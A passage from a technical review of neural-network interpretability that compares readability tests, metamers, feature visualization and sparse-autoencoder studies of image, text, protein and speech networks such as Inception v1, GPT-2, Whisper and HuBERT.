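Here x̄ is the average activation. For one autoencoder in RumiFold, the figure was 9 percent. A small error can still matter if the network depends on the missing part, so a stricter test puts the copy back into the running network and measures its loss, which is how wrong its outputs are:

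$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{copy}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

If the loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the copy and 8.0 with every activation in the layer set to zero, the score is (8.0 − 3.2)/(8.0 − 3.0) = 0.96. This score can overstate how good the copy is, because zeroing a whole layer often raises the loss so much that even a mediocre copy scores well.

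Bills and colleagues proposed a similar test for descriptions. It replaces a neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measures how far the network's output moves, D(predicted). It then does the same with the neuron fixed at its average, D(average). The score is

$$1 - \frac{D(\text{predicted})}{D(\text{average})}$$

A score of 1 means the description was good enough to leave the output unchanged, and 0 means it was no better than the average. Because the test takes a lot of compute, they mostly used the correlation instead, as Atkinson and Feucht explain.

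Researchers can calculate the loss recovered without looking at any inputs, so the test works on any network, including a robot policy. But it doesn't measure readability, because a dictionary that listed the layer's own units would reproduce every activation perfectly without making the layer any easier to read.

### Why the scores do not share a scale

| Test | Judge | Score without any understanding | What it requires |
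|---|---|---|---|
| Two-image choice | People | 50%, or up to 60% by elimination | Inputs people can see |
| Automated choice | Image-similarity program | 0.5 | Human ratings to copy |
| Explain and simulate | Language model | A correlation near 0 | Readable inputs, or facts about them in words |
| Odd one out | People or a language model | 20% | Inputs the judge can read |
| Concept matching | Database | Depends on how common the label is | An existing catalogue |
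| Loss recovered | The network's own loss | 0 with the layer zeroed | No human knowledge of the input |

Converting all the scores to a range from "guessing" to "perfect" would not make them comparable, because 80 percent on the two-image choice means that people can see a pattern, while an F1 of 0.8 means that a feature matches something biologists have already named. Even two F1 scores can differ in meaning, because F1 depends on how many residues the label covers. A feature that was active on every residue would get 0.67 for a label that covered half of them, and close to 0 for the 12-residue binding site.

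The matched networks for ordinary and shuffled pixels have identical hidden activations, so both would have the same loss recovered and the same F1 scores when their units are matched to the images' class labels. But on the two-image choice, people who saw the shuffled images would do little better than chance, except on units that respond to overall colour or brightness.

A test can also become less accurate when researchers apply it to another modality. Paulo and Belrose adapted the image-similarity method to text by measuring whether passages that activate a feature resemble each other. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with human scores on the odd-one-out task, compared with 0.84 for a language model doing that task. They suspect that the small program they used gave too little weight to the tokens on which the feature was active.

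Studies of sound use other measures. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) report the share of features they had to remove from speech networks to erase a concept, which was 19 to 27 percent. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how much worse a program recognises accents from sparse features than from the original activations.

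No study appears to have scored networks for images, text, proteins and robot states with one test of readability. The closest is *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether people could recognise metamers made from image networks and from sound networks. Metamers are artificial inputs that produce nearly the same activations at a chosen layer as a real input. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the images belonged to 16 categories and the sound task had 793 possible words, so guessing would be right 6.25 percent of the time for images and 0.13 percent for words. The study also covered only inputs that people can perceive. Nobody could take the same test with a list of joint angles, because people don't recognise the real lists either.

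Researchers can still compare networks that take the same kind of input, such as a trained network and one with scrambled weights. When Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of their protein network, the features that matched complex biological concepts disappeared. Researchers can use this control to show that a network has learned something people have a name for, whatever its input, but not to show that a protein network is half as readable as an image network.

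## How readability changes with distance from the input

Weights become harder to interpret with every layer away from the input. A program can draw AlexNet's first-layer filters as colour images, for example, but not its second-layer filters. Units and features often do not become harder to interpret in deeper layers, because researchers can look directly at the inputs that activate them.

### Multiplying weights back to the input

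Researchers can express a second-layer weight in terms of pixels by multiplying it with the first-layer weights behind it. If a second-layer unit has a weight of 0.5 on channel 17, and channel 17 has a weight of 0.2 on a certain red pixel, this path contributes 0.1 to the unit's overall weight on that pixel. Adding up all the paths gives

$$E = W_2W_1$$

where W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights in the two layers. *Visualizing Weights* calls the results expanded weights. In AlexNet, they turn a second-layer filter with 64 channels back into one with three, which a program can draw as a colour image of 51 by 51 pixels. The image is only approximate, because the product leaves out ReLU. It also leaves out pooling, a step that shrinks a layer's output by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

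Expanded weights can reveal a simpler pattern than direct weights. One unit in Inception v1 responds to patches with a black-and-white centre, and its strongest direct weights connect it to several units that distinguish black and white from colour. Its expanded weights, one layer further back, show that these connections together detect an absence of colour in the centre. Expanded weights also let researchers skip bottleneck layers, which squeeze the activations into so few channels that each often responds to several unrelated things. In these cases, a unit's connections to a more distant layer are easier to interpret than its connections to the nearest one.

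Expanded weights can also be badly wrong. Suppose L and R measure the amount of fine detail on the left and right of an image patch. One unit computes ReLU(L − R), another computes ReLU(R − L), and a boundary detector adds the two. If L is 5 and R is 2, the first two units output 3 and 0, so the detector outputs 3. If L is 2 and R is 5, it again outputs 3. But the detector's expanded weight on L is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, and its expanded weight on R is also zero. Someone who saw only the expanded weights would conclude that fine detail has no effect on the detector, even though the detector responds only to fine detail. In Inception v1, units two layers back strongly affect some boundary detectors, but these effects cancel in the expanded weights.

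One remedy is to compute the weights separately for each input. When L is 5 and R is 2, only the first unit is active, so the detector's effective weights are 1 on L and −1 on R. When L is 2 and R is 5, the signs reverse. Each set of weights is correct for its own input, but the researcher then has many sets to combine. Each further layer adds more functions like ReLU, and so more opportunities for effects to cancel. Over many layers, the expanded weights in Inception v1 form smooth patterns that resemble drawings of electron orbitals, and *Visualizing Weights* says it is not clear how to interpret them.

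### Inputs that a layer cannot tell apart

Metamers show which differences between inputs have no effect on a layer. To make one, a researcher chooses a target, such as a photograph, and records its activations at one layer. A program then starts from random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the mismatch between the noise's activations and the target's. It adjusts all the pixels slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeats this until the activations nearly match. This is gradient descent, the method used to train networks, applied to the pixels instead of the weights.

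For example, a layer might have one unit that adds two pixels. The target's pixels are 0.9 and 0.1, so the unit's activation is 1.0. The noise's pixels are 0.2 and 0.4, which add up to 0.6. Both pixels affect the sum equally, so gradient descent raises both by the same amount and ends at 0.4 and 0.6. The sum is now 1.0, as in the target, but the target is brighter on the left and the metamer on the right.

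*Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) describes metamers of natural images and speech made for several layers of image and audio networks. People could recognise the metamers from early layers but not those from deep layers. In the audio networks, this failure was partly due to pooling, which can turn rapid changes in a signal into false slow ones. Modifying the networks to reduce this effect made the metamers easier to recognise, except those from the deepest layers.

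The decline in readability with depth is partly unavoidable. If two inputs produce identical activations at layer 3, and layer 4 receives nothing else, they also produce identical activations at layer 4. The set of exact metamers can therefore grow with depth but never shrink. This doesn't explain why deep metamers look or sound like noise to people. Feather and colleagues found that other networks began to fail to recognise the metamers at roughly the same depth as people did, which suggests that deep metamers reflect peculiarities of the network that produced them. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this explanation. Late-layer metamers of single networks were again unrecognisable, but metamers that matched several networks at once could look natural and recognisable.

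### How the method affects the result

A photograph has many metamers at a deep layer, and gradient descent finds only some of them. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, argue that earlier studies disagreed about deep layers mainly because they searched for metamers differently. The general form of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{\lVert g(x_t)-g(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert g(x_t)\rVert_2} + \lambda R(x)$$

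where x_t is the target, x is the image that the program is changing, and g gives the activations at the chosen layer. The first term is the mismatch. The second, R, is an optional preference for certain kinds of image, and λ sets its strength.

Feather and colleagues used no such preference. Some other researchers chose an R that favours smooth images, which look more natural, and concluded that even late layers respond to much the same things as people. Nanda and colleagues also tried an R that rewards images for looking different from the target, and found unrecognisable metamers for every network they tested. They recommend leaving R out when comparing networks, so their criticism doesn't overturn the 2019 result. But it does mean that the result describes the metamers a search from noise tends to find, and that a deep layer can also have metamers people would recognise.

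Training also matters a great deal. Nanda and colleagues asked people whether a metamer made without R looked more like the photograph it was meant to match or the noise it started from. People chose the photograph 5.3 percent of the time for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 99.5 percent of the time for one with adversarial training. Adversarial training uses images with small changes designed to make the network fail, so that the network learns not to depend on details that people would hardly notice. It doesn't always work this well. For a VGG16 trained adversarially on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, people chose the photograph only 38.8 percent of the time.

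In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) looked for the most extreme changes to an image that leave an output unit's activation nearly the same. They started from an image that strongly activates a unit, such as the one for "cup", and used a program to search for images that differed greatly from it in their pixels or in their activations in a middle or late layer. Large differences in the pixels mostly affected brightness and contrast, those in the middle layer affected texture and colour, and those in the late layer affected viewpoint or the number of objects.

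Twenty-five people sorted such images into 12 categories, so guessing would be right about 8 percent of the time. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the images were harder to recognise at deeper stages. An ordinary ResNet-50's images became easier to recognise with depth, but they were harder to recognise than the other network's at every stage. Tausani and colleagues also tried adversarial training that limits the largest change to any single pixel, rather than the overall size of the change. With this training, recognition stayed high or rose with depth, but it was measured using other networks rather than people.

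This experiment measures something different from the metamer studies, which its results appear to contradict. A metamer has to match all the activations at a layer, while these images have to differ as much as possible at a layer and match only one unit at the output. The unit under study is always in the output layer, so the experiment doesn't rank layers by readability. A generator trained on natural images also produced the images, which probably made them easier to recognise, as a preference for smooth images does. Still, the opposite trends in two networks of the same design show that depth alone does not determine whether people can recognise what a network tolerates.

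### Counting the free directions

*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* includes a formula for the number of independent ways in which an input can change slightly without affecting a layer. Let the input x have d numbers and the layer f have m units. For a very small change δ,

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J\delta$$

where J, the Jacobian, is a table with m rows and d columns. Each entry tells how fast one unit's activation changes with one input number. The activations stay the same if Jδ = 0. The rank r of J is the number of independent directions in which a change to the input does affect the layer. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, the changes that satisfy Jδ = 0 then form a space of dimension

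$$d - r$$

The local metamer dimension is d − r, the number of free directions. In the example with two pixels, J is the single row (1, 1), so d = 2, r = 1 and there is one free direction, which raises one pixel and lowers the other by the same amount. Lowering the first pixel by 0.5 and raising the second by 0.5 changes the target (0.9, 0.1) into the metamer (0.4, 0.6).

The Jacobian's rank can't exceed the number of units, so layers with fewer units than input numbers always have metamers. A ResNet-50 usually takes in 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Its first layer outputs 802,816 numbers, enough that it may have no free directions. The last hidden layer has only 2,048 units, so every photograph has at least 148,480 free directions there. Later layers can't restore lost rank, because the Jacobian of two successive layers is the product J₂J₁, whose rank never exceeds that of J₁.

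The minimum number of free directions may help explain why early metamers tend to be recognisable, but it can't by itself explain the differences between networks. The ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s have layers of the same sizes, and so the same minimum number of free directions, yet people matched the adversarially trained network's metamers to the photograph almost every time and the ordinary network's almost never. Recognisability depends on whether the free directions change something that people notice.

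For graph networks, nobody can check this by looking. These networks take in items and the links between them, such as scientific papers that cite each other, and each item has a list of features, such as the words that appear in the paper. The study of graph networks kept the links fixed, searched for new features that matched a layer's activations, and replaced the human judge with cosine similarity:

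$$S = \frac{\langle X, X'\rangle}{\lVert X\rVert\,\lVert X'\rVert}$$

X and X′ are the original and new features. S is 1 if the two have the same proportions throughout, and 0 if no feature is active in both. On Cora, a collection of papers, the first-layer metamers of one common network had a similarity of only 0.114 to the originals, although the network gave 96.4 percent of the papers the same label as before. The metamers of these networks therefore differ greatly from the originals even at the first layer. The formula suggests a reason, since a paper in Cora has 1,433 features and a first layer of 64 units would leave at least 1,369 free directions.

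For four-layer networks, the study combined similarity and agreement of labels into a consistency score. The score fell from the first layer to the third on all five datasets. It rose when the hidden layers were wider, as the formula would predict.

However, cosine similarity is a poor measure of what people can recognise. Shuffling the pixels of two photographs in the same way leaves their cosine similarity unchanged but makes both unrecognisable. The graph study therefore shows that deeper layers tolerate larger changes to the numbers, but it does not show that those layers are harder to read.

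### Why text has no exact metamers

Language models have the same imbalance between inputs and units. In the smallest GPT-2, each token enters as 768 numbers, so a 100-token passage enters as 76,800. The activations at the last token are 768 numbers, which leaves at least 76,032 free directions. But almost every step along them leads to numbers that don't correspond to any text. Only a finite number of points in this space are passages, and two passages would be indistinguishable from the activations only if they produced exactly the same ones.

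In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different passages practically never produce the same activations in standard language models. The distance between two passages' activations is a very smooth function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that random starting weights have no chance of landing on it. The first case is impossible because some weights always separate the two passages. In the second, gradient descent can't move the weights onto the thin set either. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, and it doesn't cover weights that have been rounded or chosen to make activations match. In billions of comparisons on six models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two passages with the same activations. In the smallest GPT-2, the distances between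 passages' activations grew with depth.

A program can recover the exact input text from the activations at a single layer. It tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the activations at the first position, keeps that token, and repeats this for each later position. This works because the activations at each position depend only on the token there and the tokens before it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that only one text can fit the activations, so the remaining difficulty is finding it efficiently.

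Depth doesn't necessarily destroy information about the input. A program can recover the exact text of a passage from the activations in a deep layer of a language model, but this doesn't make the layer's features readable, because recovering the text doesn't show what any one feature responds to. Two different passages can also still be approximate metamers, meaning that their activations are so similar that the rest of the model gives nearly the same output for both.

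### Scores from one layer to the next

Several studies have scored units or features at different depths, and their results disagree.

**Image networks.** *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, compared interpretability scores across the layers of 835 networks. It is the conference version of the 2024 study that automated the two-image choice. Average scores started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, then rose steadily until they dropped again in the last tenth. In convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between depth and score was 0.85. It was calculated from averages over 30 groups of layers, so single layers follow the trend less closely.

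Deeper image units were therefore mostly easier to read, although the metamers might suggest the opposite. The two results are compatible because the two-image choice uses only real photographs. A unit that responds to every photograph of a dog is easy to read on photographs, even if certain patterns of noise also activate it.

Zimmermann and colleagues also found that wider layers scored higher. Many image networks get wider with depth, so width might account for part of the trend. Training also contributes, since in a ResNet-50 the first pass through the training images greatly improved the scores of deep layers but not those of early ones. The team left out the first and last layers of every network, which matter most for testing the idea of nearness.

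Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers. The descriptions generally scored low, and scores fell with depth, according to Atkinson and Feucht, who also report a decline in later layers in a separate study of the language model BERT. At layer 10, the average correlation for neurons was 0.147. Bills and colleagues then searched that layer for directions that would be easy to describe, and these averaged 0.718. The comparison is uneven because the researchers selected the directions for high scores, but it shows that a layer with hard-to-describe neurons can contain directions that are easy to describe.

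The descriptions also covered only the text that activates a neuron, which makes late neurons seem less readable than they are if they mainly affect which word comes next.

**Features in language models.** *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders at six depths of Gemma-2-2B, from layer 0 to layer 25. The middle layers, 10 and 15, scored highest. The test uses 5,000 pairs of short stories about the same subject with opposite content, such as a powerful computer and a useless one. For each pair, it measures the largest difference in any feature's average activation between the two stories, and the largest departure of any feature from its usual activity across all the pairs. The score is the sum of these two measurements, minus a penalty for having many active features.

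The score is an indirect measure of readability, because no person or language model tries to say what the features mean. For autoencoders that also had SAEBench scores, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.71. The autoencoders used to compare depths had no SAEBench scores, so Gulko and colleagues couldn't check that result in the same way. The stories may also put early layers at a disadvantage, if many features in those layers respond to how words are written rather than what they mean. A feature for capital letters is easy to describe, but it would hardly distinguish a story about a powerful computer from one about a useless computer.

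### Whether the output counts as near

Late layers might also be easy to read because they are close to the network's output. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) steered features at five depths of Gemma-2-2B and had a language model describe the tokens that each feature promotes. They scored each description by the share of the increase in token likelihood that it covered, minus a penalty if it also covered tokens that became less likely. The language model could run further tests and revise its descriptions, which averaged 66.7 percent, compared with 27.8 percent for an earlier method without such revision. The scores were also more consistent across layers, so some of the earlier method's variation between layers came from the method rather than from how close each layer is to the output.

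However, a feature's output can't simply replace its input as a source of meaning. Among features with reliable descriptions of both input and output, 70.7 percent had a different meaning at each. Liu and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on words about cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely", so its output alone wouldn't show that it responds to cats.

CE-Bench found that the middle layers of a language model were the easiest to read, and in image networks the early dip in readability comes well before the middle. Both results are evidence against the idea that readability depends only on distance to the nearer end, which would make the middle layers the hardest to read. The drop in the last tenth of image networks is weaker evidence, because the two-image choice doesn't measure a unit's effect on the output.

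Distance from the input matters for understanding what activates a feature, and distance from the output matters for understanding what it does. For weights, each step away from either end adds another set of values to interpret. A researcher studying units or features can skip these steps, for example by looking at the photographs or passages that activate a unit in layer 20 without understanding the 19 layers before it. This works at any depth, but only if the researcher can see what the inputs have in common.

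## Networks that take in images and sound

Researchers have explained more of the internals of image networks than of sound networks. In Inception v1, they have traced how edge detectors combine to form curve detectors, and how window and wheel detectors combine to form a car detector. In sound networks, they have mostly matched single units or features to speech sounds, noises and languages.

### Generating a picture for a unit

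Feature visualization, which generates an image that strongly activates a chosen unit, works much like the search for metamers. A program again starts from random noise and adjusts all the pixels slightly many times, but each adjustment raises one unit's activation instead of bringing a whole layer's activations closer to a target's. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes one step as

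$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

where x is the image, f(x) is the unit's activation and η is the size of the step. The network's weights stay fixed. For example, a unit might subtract the right pixel of a two-pixel image from the left one. If both pixels start at 0.5, the activation is 0. Raising the left pixel raises the activation and raising the right pixel lowers it, so with η = 0.1 the first step gives 0.6 and 0.4, and the activation becomes 0.2. After five steps the pixels are 1 and 0, the brightest and darkest possible values, and the picture shows a vertical edge.

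Photographs that activate the unit would be simpler to collect, but they can be ambiguous. If every such photograph shows a dog on grass, the researcher can't tell whether the unit responds to the dog or the grass. A generated picture should contain only what raises the activation.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses these pictures as labels. For one position in a photograph, a program lists the active units, strongest first, and shows each unit's picture beside its activation. The article calls this list a semantic dictionary. For a photograph of a Labrador, the pictures include a floppy ear, a snout and fur. The program can also estimate each unit's contribution to the answer "Labrador retriever" by multiplying the unit's activation by the rate at which the answer's score rises with that activation. If the ear unit has an activation of 4 and the rate is 0.5, its estimated contribution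 is 2. All the examples come from GoogLeNet (Inception v1), which the article chose because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", so other networks may give less helpful dictionaries.

### From edges to a car

Once researchers have used pictures to work out what the units represent, they can interpret the weights between those units and trace a circuit, which is a group of units and the weights through which they compute something.

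A network can detect a curve by combining edge detectors. To detect an arch, a unit needs positive weights on rising edges at the left, flat edges at the top and falling edges at the right. Negative weights on the opposite slopes stop it from responding to a bowl. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes how researchers worked out the curve-detecting algorithm in Inception v1 from its weights and then built an artificial version by hand. When they tested both versions on drawn curves of many radii and orientations, the artificial detectors responded approximately as the learned ones did. This is better evidence for their account of the algorithm than a picture of the unit, because detectors built from a wrong account would probably have behaved differently.

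According to *Zoom In*, a circle detector in the same network combines curves, and a car detector combines wheels and windows. *Visualizing Weights* shows how these parts are arranged in the car detector. For each position in the unit's grid of weights, the paper presents a picture generated for the mixture of channels that the weights favour there. Windows appeared in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones, so the unit responds to windows above wheels. The method generates only one picture per position, so it would not reveal that a position responds to several unrelated things.

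### Whether the pictures can be trusted

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which the generated pictures have nothing to do with how the units respond to photographs. In one example, they wanted a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose picture shows a doughnut. They took a feather unit F and a doughnut unit D, and trained a classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that feature visualization produces. The deceptive unit in effect computes

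$$A = \text{ReLU}(D - kE) + \text{ReLU}(F - k(1-E))$$

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During feature visualization, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The program therefore generates a doughnut. When Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in Inception v1's last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. With another method, which needs no classifier, they gave all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical pictures without any loss of accuracy.

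Ordinary networks don't contain circuits designed to deceive, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception v1. They generated a picture for each output class, such as "cat", and compared the activations it caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs. A score of 1 means that the picture's activations are as similar to those of cat photographs as the activations of two cat photographs are to each other, and 0 means that they are no more similar than those of photographs from different classes. The scores were close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only after that. The picture and the photographs both activate the "cat" unit, but mostly through different units in earlier layers.

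Their third argument is mathematical. Knowing which input activates a unit most doesn't help much in predicting its response to other inputs. For instance, two units might both have their highest activation, 10, for the same picture of a dog, but for every other animal one might have an activation of 9 and the other 0. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the inputs with the highest and lowest activations doesn't guarantee that a person can predict a new input's activation, or even whether it will be nearer the highest or the lowest. A full guarantee is possible only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with one input number.

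The proof concerns what can be guaranteed, so it doesn't show how often the pictures mislead in trained networks. The proof also applies to photographs if a researcher looks only at those that activate a unit most. The test on Inception v1 is more worrying in practice, but it covered only pictures for output units, and circuit research depends mainly on hidden units. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to suggest explanations and other methods to confirm them. The hand-built curve detectors are one such confirmation.

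Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) observe in *VITAL* that current methods of making these pictures often produce repetitive patterns that people can't recognise. Their method guides the search with statistics of the activations that real images produce, and they report more understandable pictures for several modern networks. But a picture can become easier to recognise without becoming more accurate, so it would be useful to test this method too by comparing the activations its pictures produce with those that photographs produce.

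The circuits above come from a network introduced in 2014. DINOv2's low score in the click test by Colin and colleagues suggests that newer networks may be harder to read.

### Listening to units

A person can compare nine photographs on one screen in a few seconds, but nine two-second speech clips take at least 18 seconds to play one after another, and the listener has to remember the first while hearing the last. Spectrograms can show all nine clips at once, but most people can't tell from them what was said.

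Reid (2023), in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, studied the smallest version of Whisper, a network that turns speech into text. For each neuron in the encoder, the part that processes the sound, Reid searched 10,000 two-second clips for those that activated it most, and raised the volume at the moment of highest activation. Reid labelled 40 of the first 50 neurons in one layer. Most labels were speech sounds, such as "m" or "l", but one neuron responded to a microphone turning on. Reid does not report testing whether other listeners would choose the same labels.

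Some neurons looked less simple on clips that activated them less strongly. One responded to "sh", "ch" and "j" at different levels. Sadov, in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, points out that these sounds are alike, so a lower activation could just mean a less certain "j". But Sadov also found that the neuron labelled "m" has both its strongest positive and its strongest negative activations on "m". If the activation measured how much a clip sounded like "m", a strongly negative value should mean that the sound was absent.

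Interventions show how these units affect the transcript. When Reid replaced the encoder's output for the first second of a recording with its output for an empty input, the first two words disappeared and the rest stayed the same. Sadov trained a sparse autoencoder with 200 features and found one that responded to "th". Turning it down removed "th" from several places in the transcript. As with the apostrophe feature in a language model, people can check both the sound that activates the feature and the letters that depend on it.

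### Sparse features in Whisper and HuBERT

The most detailed study of this kind is *AudioSAE*, in which Aparin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on all 12 encoder layers of Whisper small and HuBERT base. Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of recordings paired with text, while HuBERT learned without transcripts, by predicting labels for hidden stretches of speech. Both networks represent each 20-millisecond frame of audio with 768 numbers. Each autoencoder had 6,144 features, with about 50 active per frame, and was trained on nearly 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds.

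There were too many features to listen to clips for every one, so Aparin and colleagues mostly used programs to find out what the features respond to. One program searched for features that matched labelled sounds with an F1 above 0.5. It found features for laughter, sighs and sneezes in both networks, but no reliable ones for breathing or animal sounds. For some features, the team averaged the one-second spectrograms around the moments when the feature was active. If a feature marks the beginning of speech, the average spectrogram has more energy on the right than on the left. These averages led the team to a HuBERT feature for the beginning of speech and another for the end. People who can't read words from a spectrogram can therefore still use it to see when something happens.

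Aparin and colleagues also had a captioning model describe the clips and a language model combine its captions. This method found features for ringing alarms, birdsong and guitars that the dataset's labels had missed. But it described a feature for the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking", because the captioning model was trained mainly on music and other sounds.

To test for speech sounds, the team labeled a feature with a phoneme (a distinct sound of a language) if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames where the feature was active. On new recordings, a frame counted as correct if at least one active feature had the right label, even if others had the wrong one. Under this lenient rule, accuracy was 92 percent for Whisper and 89 percent for HuBERT.

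Another test used a classifier to recognise vowels from HuBERT's features when people pronounced letters of the alphabet. One or two features were enough to recognise a vowel, but erasing "A" required removing about 1,152. With a classifier whose weights were limited in size, removing 160 to 400 features was enough. The number of features that represent a vowel therefore depends heavily on how researchers test for its absence.

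**Stability.** If the features reflect the network, a second autoencoder with different random starting weights should find similar ones. Aparin and colleagues counted two features as the same if

$$\frac{\text{frames where both are active}}{\text{frames where at least one is active}} > 0.5$$

If one feature is active on frames 1 to 10 and another on frames 4 to 13, they share 7 of 13 frames, a ratio of 0.54, so they count as a match. The study made this comparison only for HuBERT. The table gives the percentage of the 6,144 features that had a match.

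| HuBERT layer | Speech | Music | Other sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 29 | 25 | 23 |
| 7 | 48 | 41 | 37 |
| 10 | 70 | 55 | 44 |
| 12 | 51 | 37 | 30 |

Over half of the features are stable in layers 10 and 12 on speech and in layer 10 on music, but nowhere else in the table, although the study's summary gives this result without those limits. In early layers, a label for one feature would usually not carry over to a second autoencoder. HuBERT and Whisper shared even fewer features, at most 180 in the layers compared.

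**Hallucinated transcripts.** Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences for recordings that contain only noise. To reduce these errors, Aparin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict them from the features, then pushed the 100 features that most influenced its predictions in the opposite direction while Whisper ran. They counted a false detection when Whisper gave a probability below 0.5 that a recording without speech contained no speech, so this measure doesn't cover what Whisper wrote. The rate of false detections fell from 37 to 11 percent, while the word error rate on real speech rose from 5.1 to 5.5 percent. Pushing the features three times as hard almost eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4 percent.

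A follow-up, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), also took into account Whisper's confidence in its text. Steering 25 features reduced the hallucination rate of Whisper small from 72.6 to 14.1 percent, and steering 10 features at each of two layers reduced that of the much larger Whisper large-v3 from 86.9 to 27.3 percent. Steering made English transcripts slightly to moderately worse and Chinese ones almost useless. On one Chinese dataset, the share of wrong characters rose from 27 to 93 percent for the small model and from 11 to 66 percent for the large one. The autoencoders had not been trained on Chinese speech, and replacing the small model's activations with their reconstructions raised its error to 36 percent even without steering.

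These experiments show that the features affect Whisper's output, but they are weak evidence that people can read the features. A classifier chose which features to push, so nobody had to know what any of them responded to. The damage to Chinese also suggests that these features do more than indicate noise.

**Brain activity.** Aparin and colleagues also compared features with electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp, from 19 people listening to an audiobook. They modelled the signal r from one electrode as a sum of earlier values of a feature's activation s:

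$$r(t) = \sum_{\tau} w(\tau)\,s(t-\tau) + \varepsilon(t)$$

The weight w(τ) shows how strongly the signal follows the feature after a delay of τ, and ε is the part the model doesn't explain. The team tested 1,000 frequently active features from each network and corrected for the number of tests. About 10 of Whisper's features and 15 of HuBERT's correlated significantly with the signal, which is more than chance would produce. Many of these features responded to particular vowels. But the correlations might arise only because the brain and the network both respond to the same changes in the sound.

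Features can also become unreliable when the input is corrupted. *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* examined seven sound encoders and found that in one version of Whisper, corrupting the recordings left the overall activations similar, but the features a classifier relied on stopped being active. Someone who had labelled those features on clean recordings could wrongly conclude that the sounds were absent.

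### Voices without names

Pluth, Zhou and Gurbani (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings*, had more trouble than Reid naming features by ear. They studied a network that summarises a speaker's voice in 192 numbers, called a speaker embedding, so that recordings of the same person get similar numbers. They trained autoencoders on embeddings of about 29,000 callers to a customer support centre and listened to recordings that activated the same feature. Most features didn't correspond to anything obvious in the sound.

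They then labelled some recordings as Spanish or English, and others as music or voice, and looked for the feature that best predicted each label. In an autoencoder with 200 features, one feature identified Spanish with 99.2 percent precision and 95.5 percent recall. Another identified hold music with 92.3 percent precision and 99.1 percent recall. Most of the recordings wrongly identified as Spanish seemed to be of native Spanish speakers speaking English, so the feature may respond partly to accent. With 300 features, the Spanish feature split into one for Spanish-speaking men and one for Spanish-speaking women. No feature stood for English, which most of the callers spoke, perhaps because the autoencoder treated it as the default.

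Pluth and colleagues chose language and music because people can label them with little doubt. Pitch, speed and emotion are less clear-cut because they vary gradually, and even a speaker's perceived gender was harder to label than the team had expected. *Analysis of Whisper Tiny Using Sparse Autoencoders* likewise found features related to accents but none that separated speakers by gender.

Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LISE*, argue that sparse autoencoders suit voices poorly. Language has thousands of separate words and ideas, but one earlier study found only 24 common descriptions of voices and another found 44, including vague ones such as "dark" and "sweet". Most voices also fall somewhere between "dark" and "bright". Wu and colleagues therefore describe each speaker embedding as a mixture of only 35 components with non-negative weights.

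Wu and colleagues tested the components on 25 listeners. For each component, a listener heard the three speakers with the highest values and the three with the lowest, then decided which group two or three new speakers belonged to. Listeners were right 83.9 percent of the time; guessing would average 50 percent. They scored 59.1 percent with components from principal component analysis, a standard method that allows negative values, and 49.0 percent with an earlier method that allows only 0 or 1. Some listeners volunteered descriptions such as "deep resonant voice". The test was easy because the new speakers also came from the extremes, ranking fourth to sixth from the top or bottom among 5,994. Wu and colleagues did not test an ordinary sparse autoencoder, so their argument against it is unproven.

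### Why images are ahead

People can perceive both images and sound, so perceivability alone can't explain why researchers have read more in image networks than in sound networks. Labels probably explain part of the difference. Pluth and colleagues couldn't name most features by listening, but with labelled recordings they found precise features for Spanish and music. More labels might not make the other 198 features readable, since this kind of search can find only what someone has thought to label.

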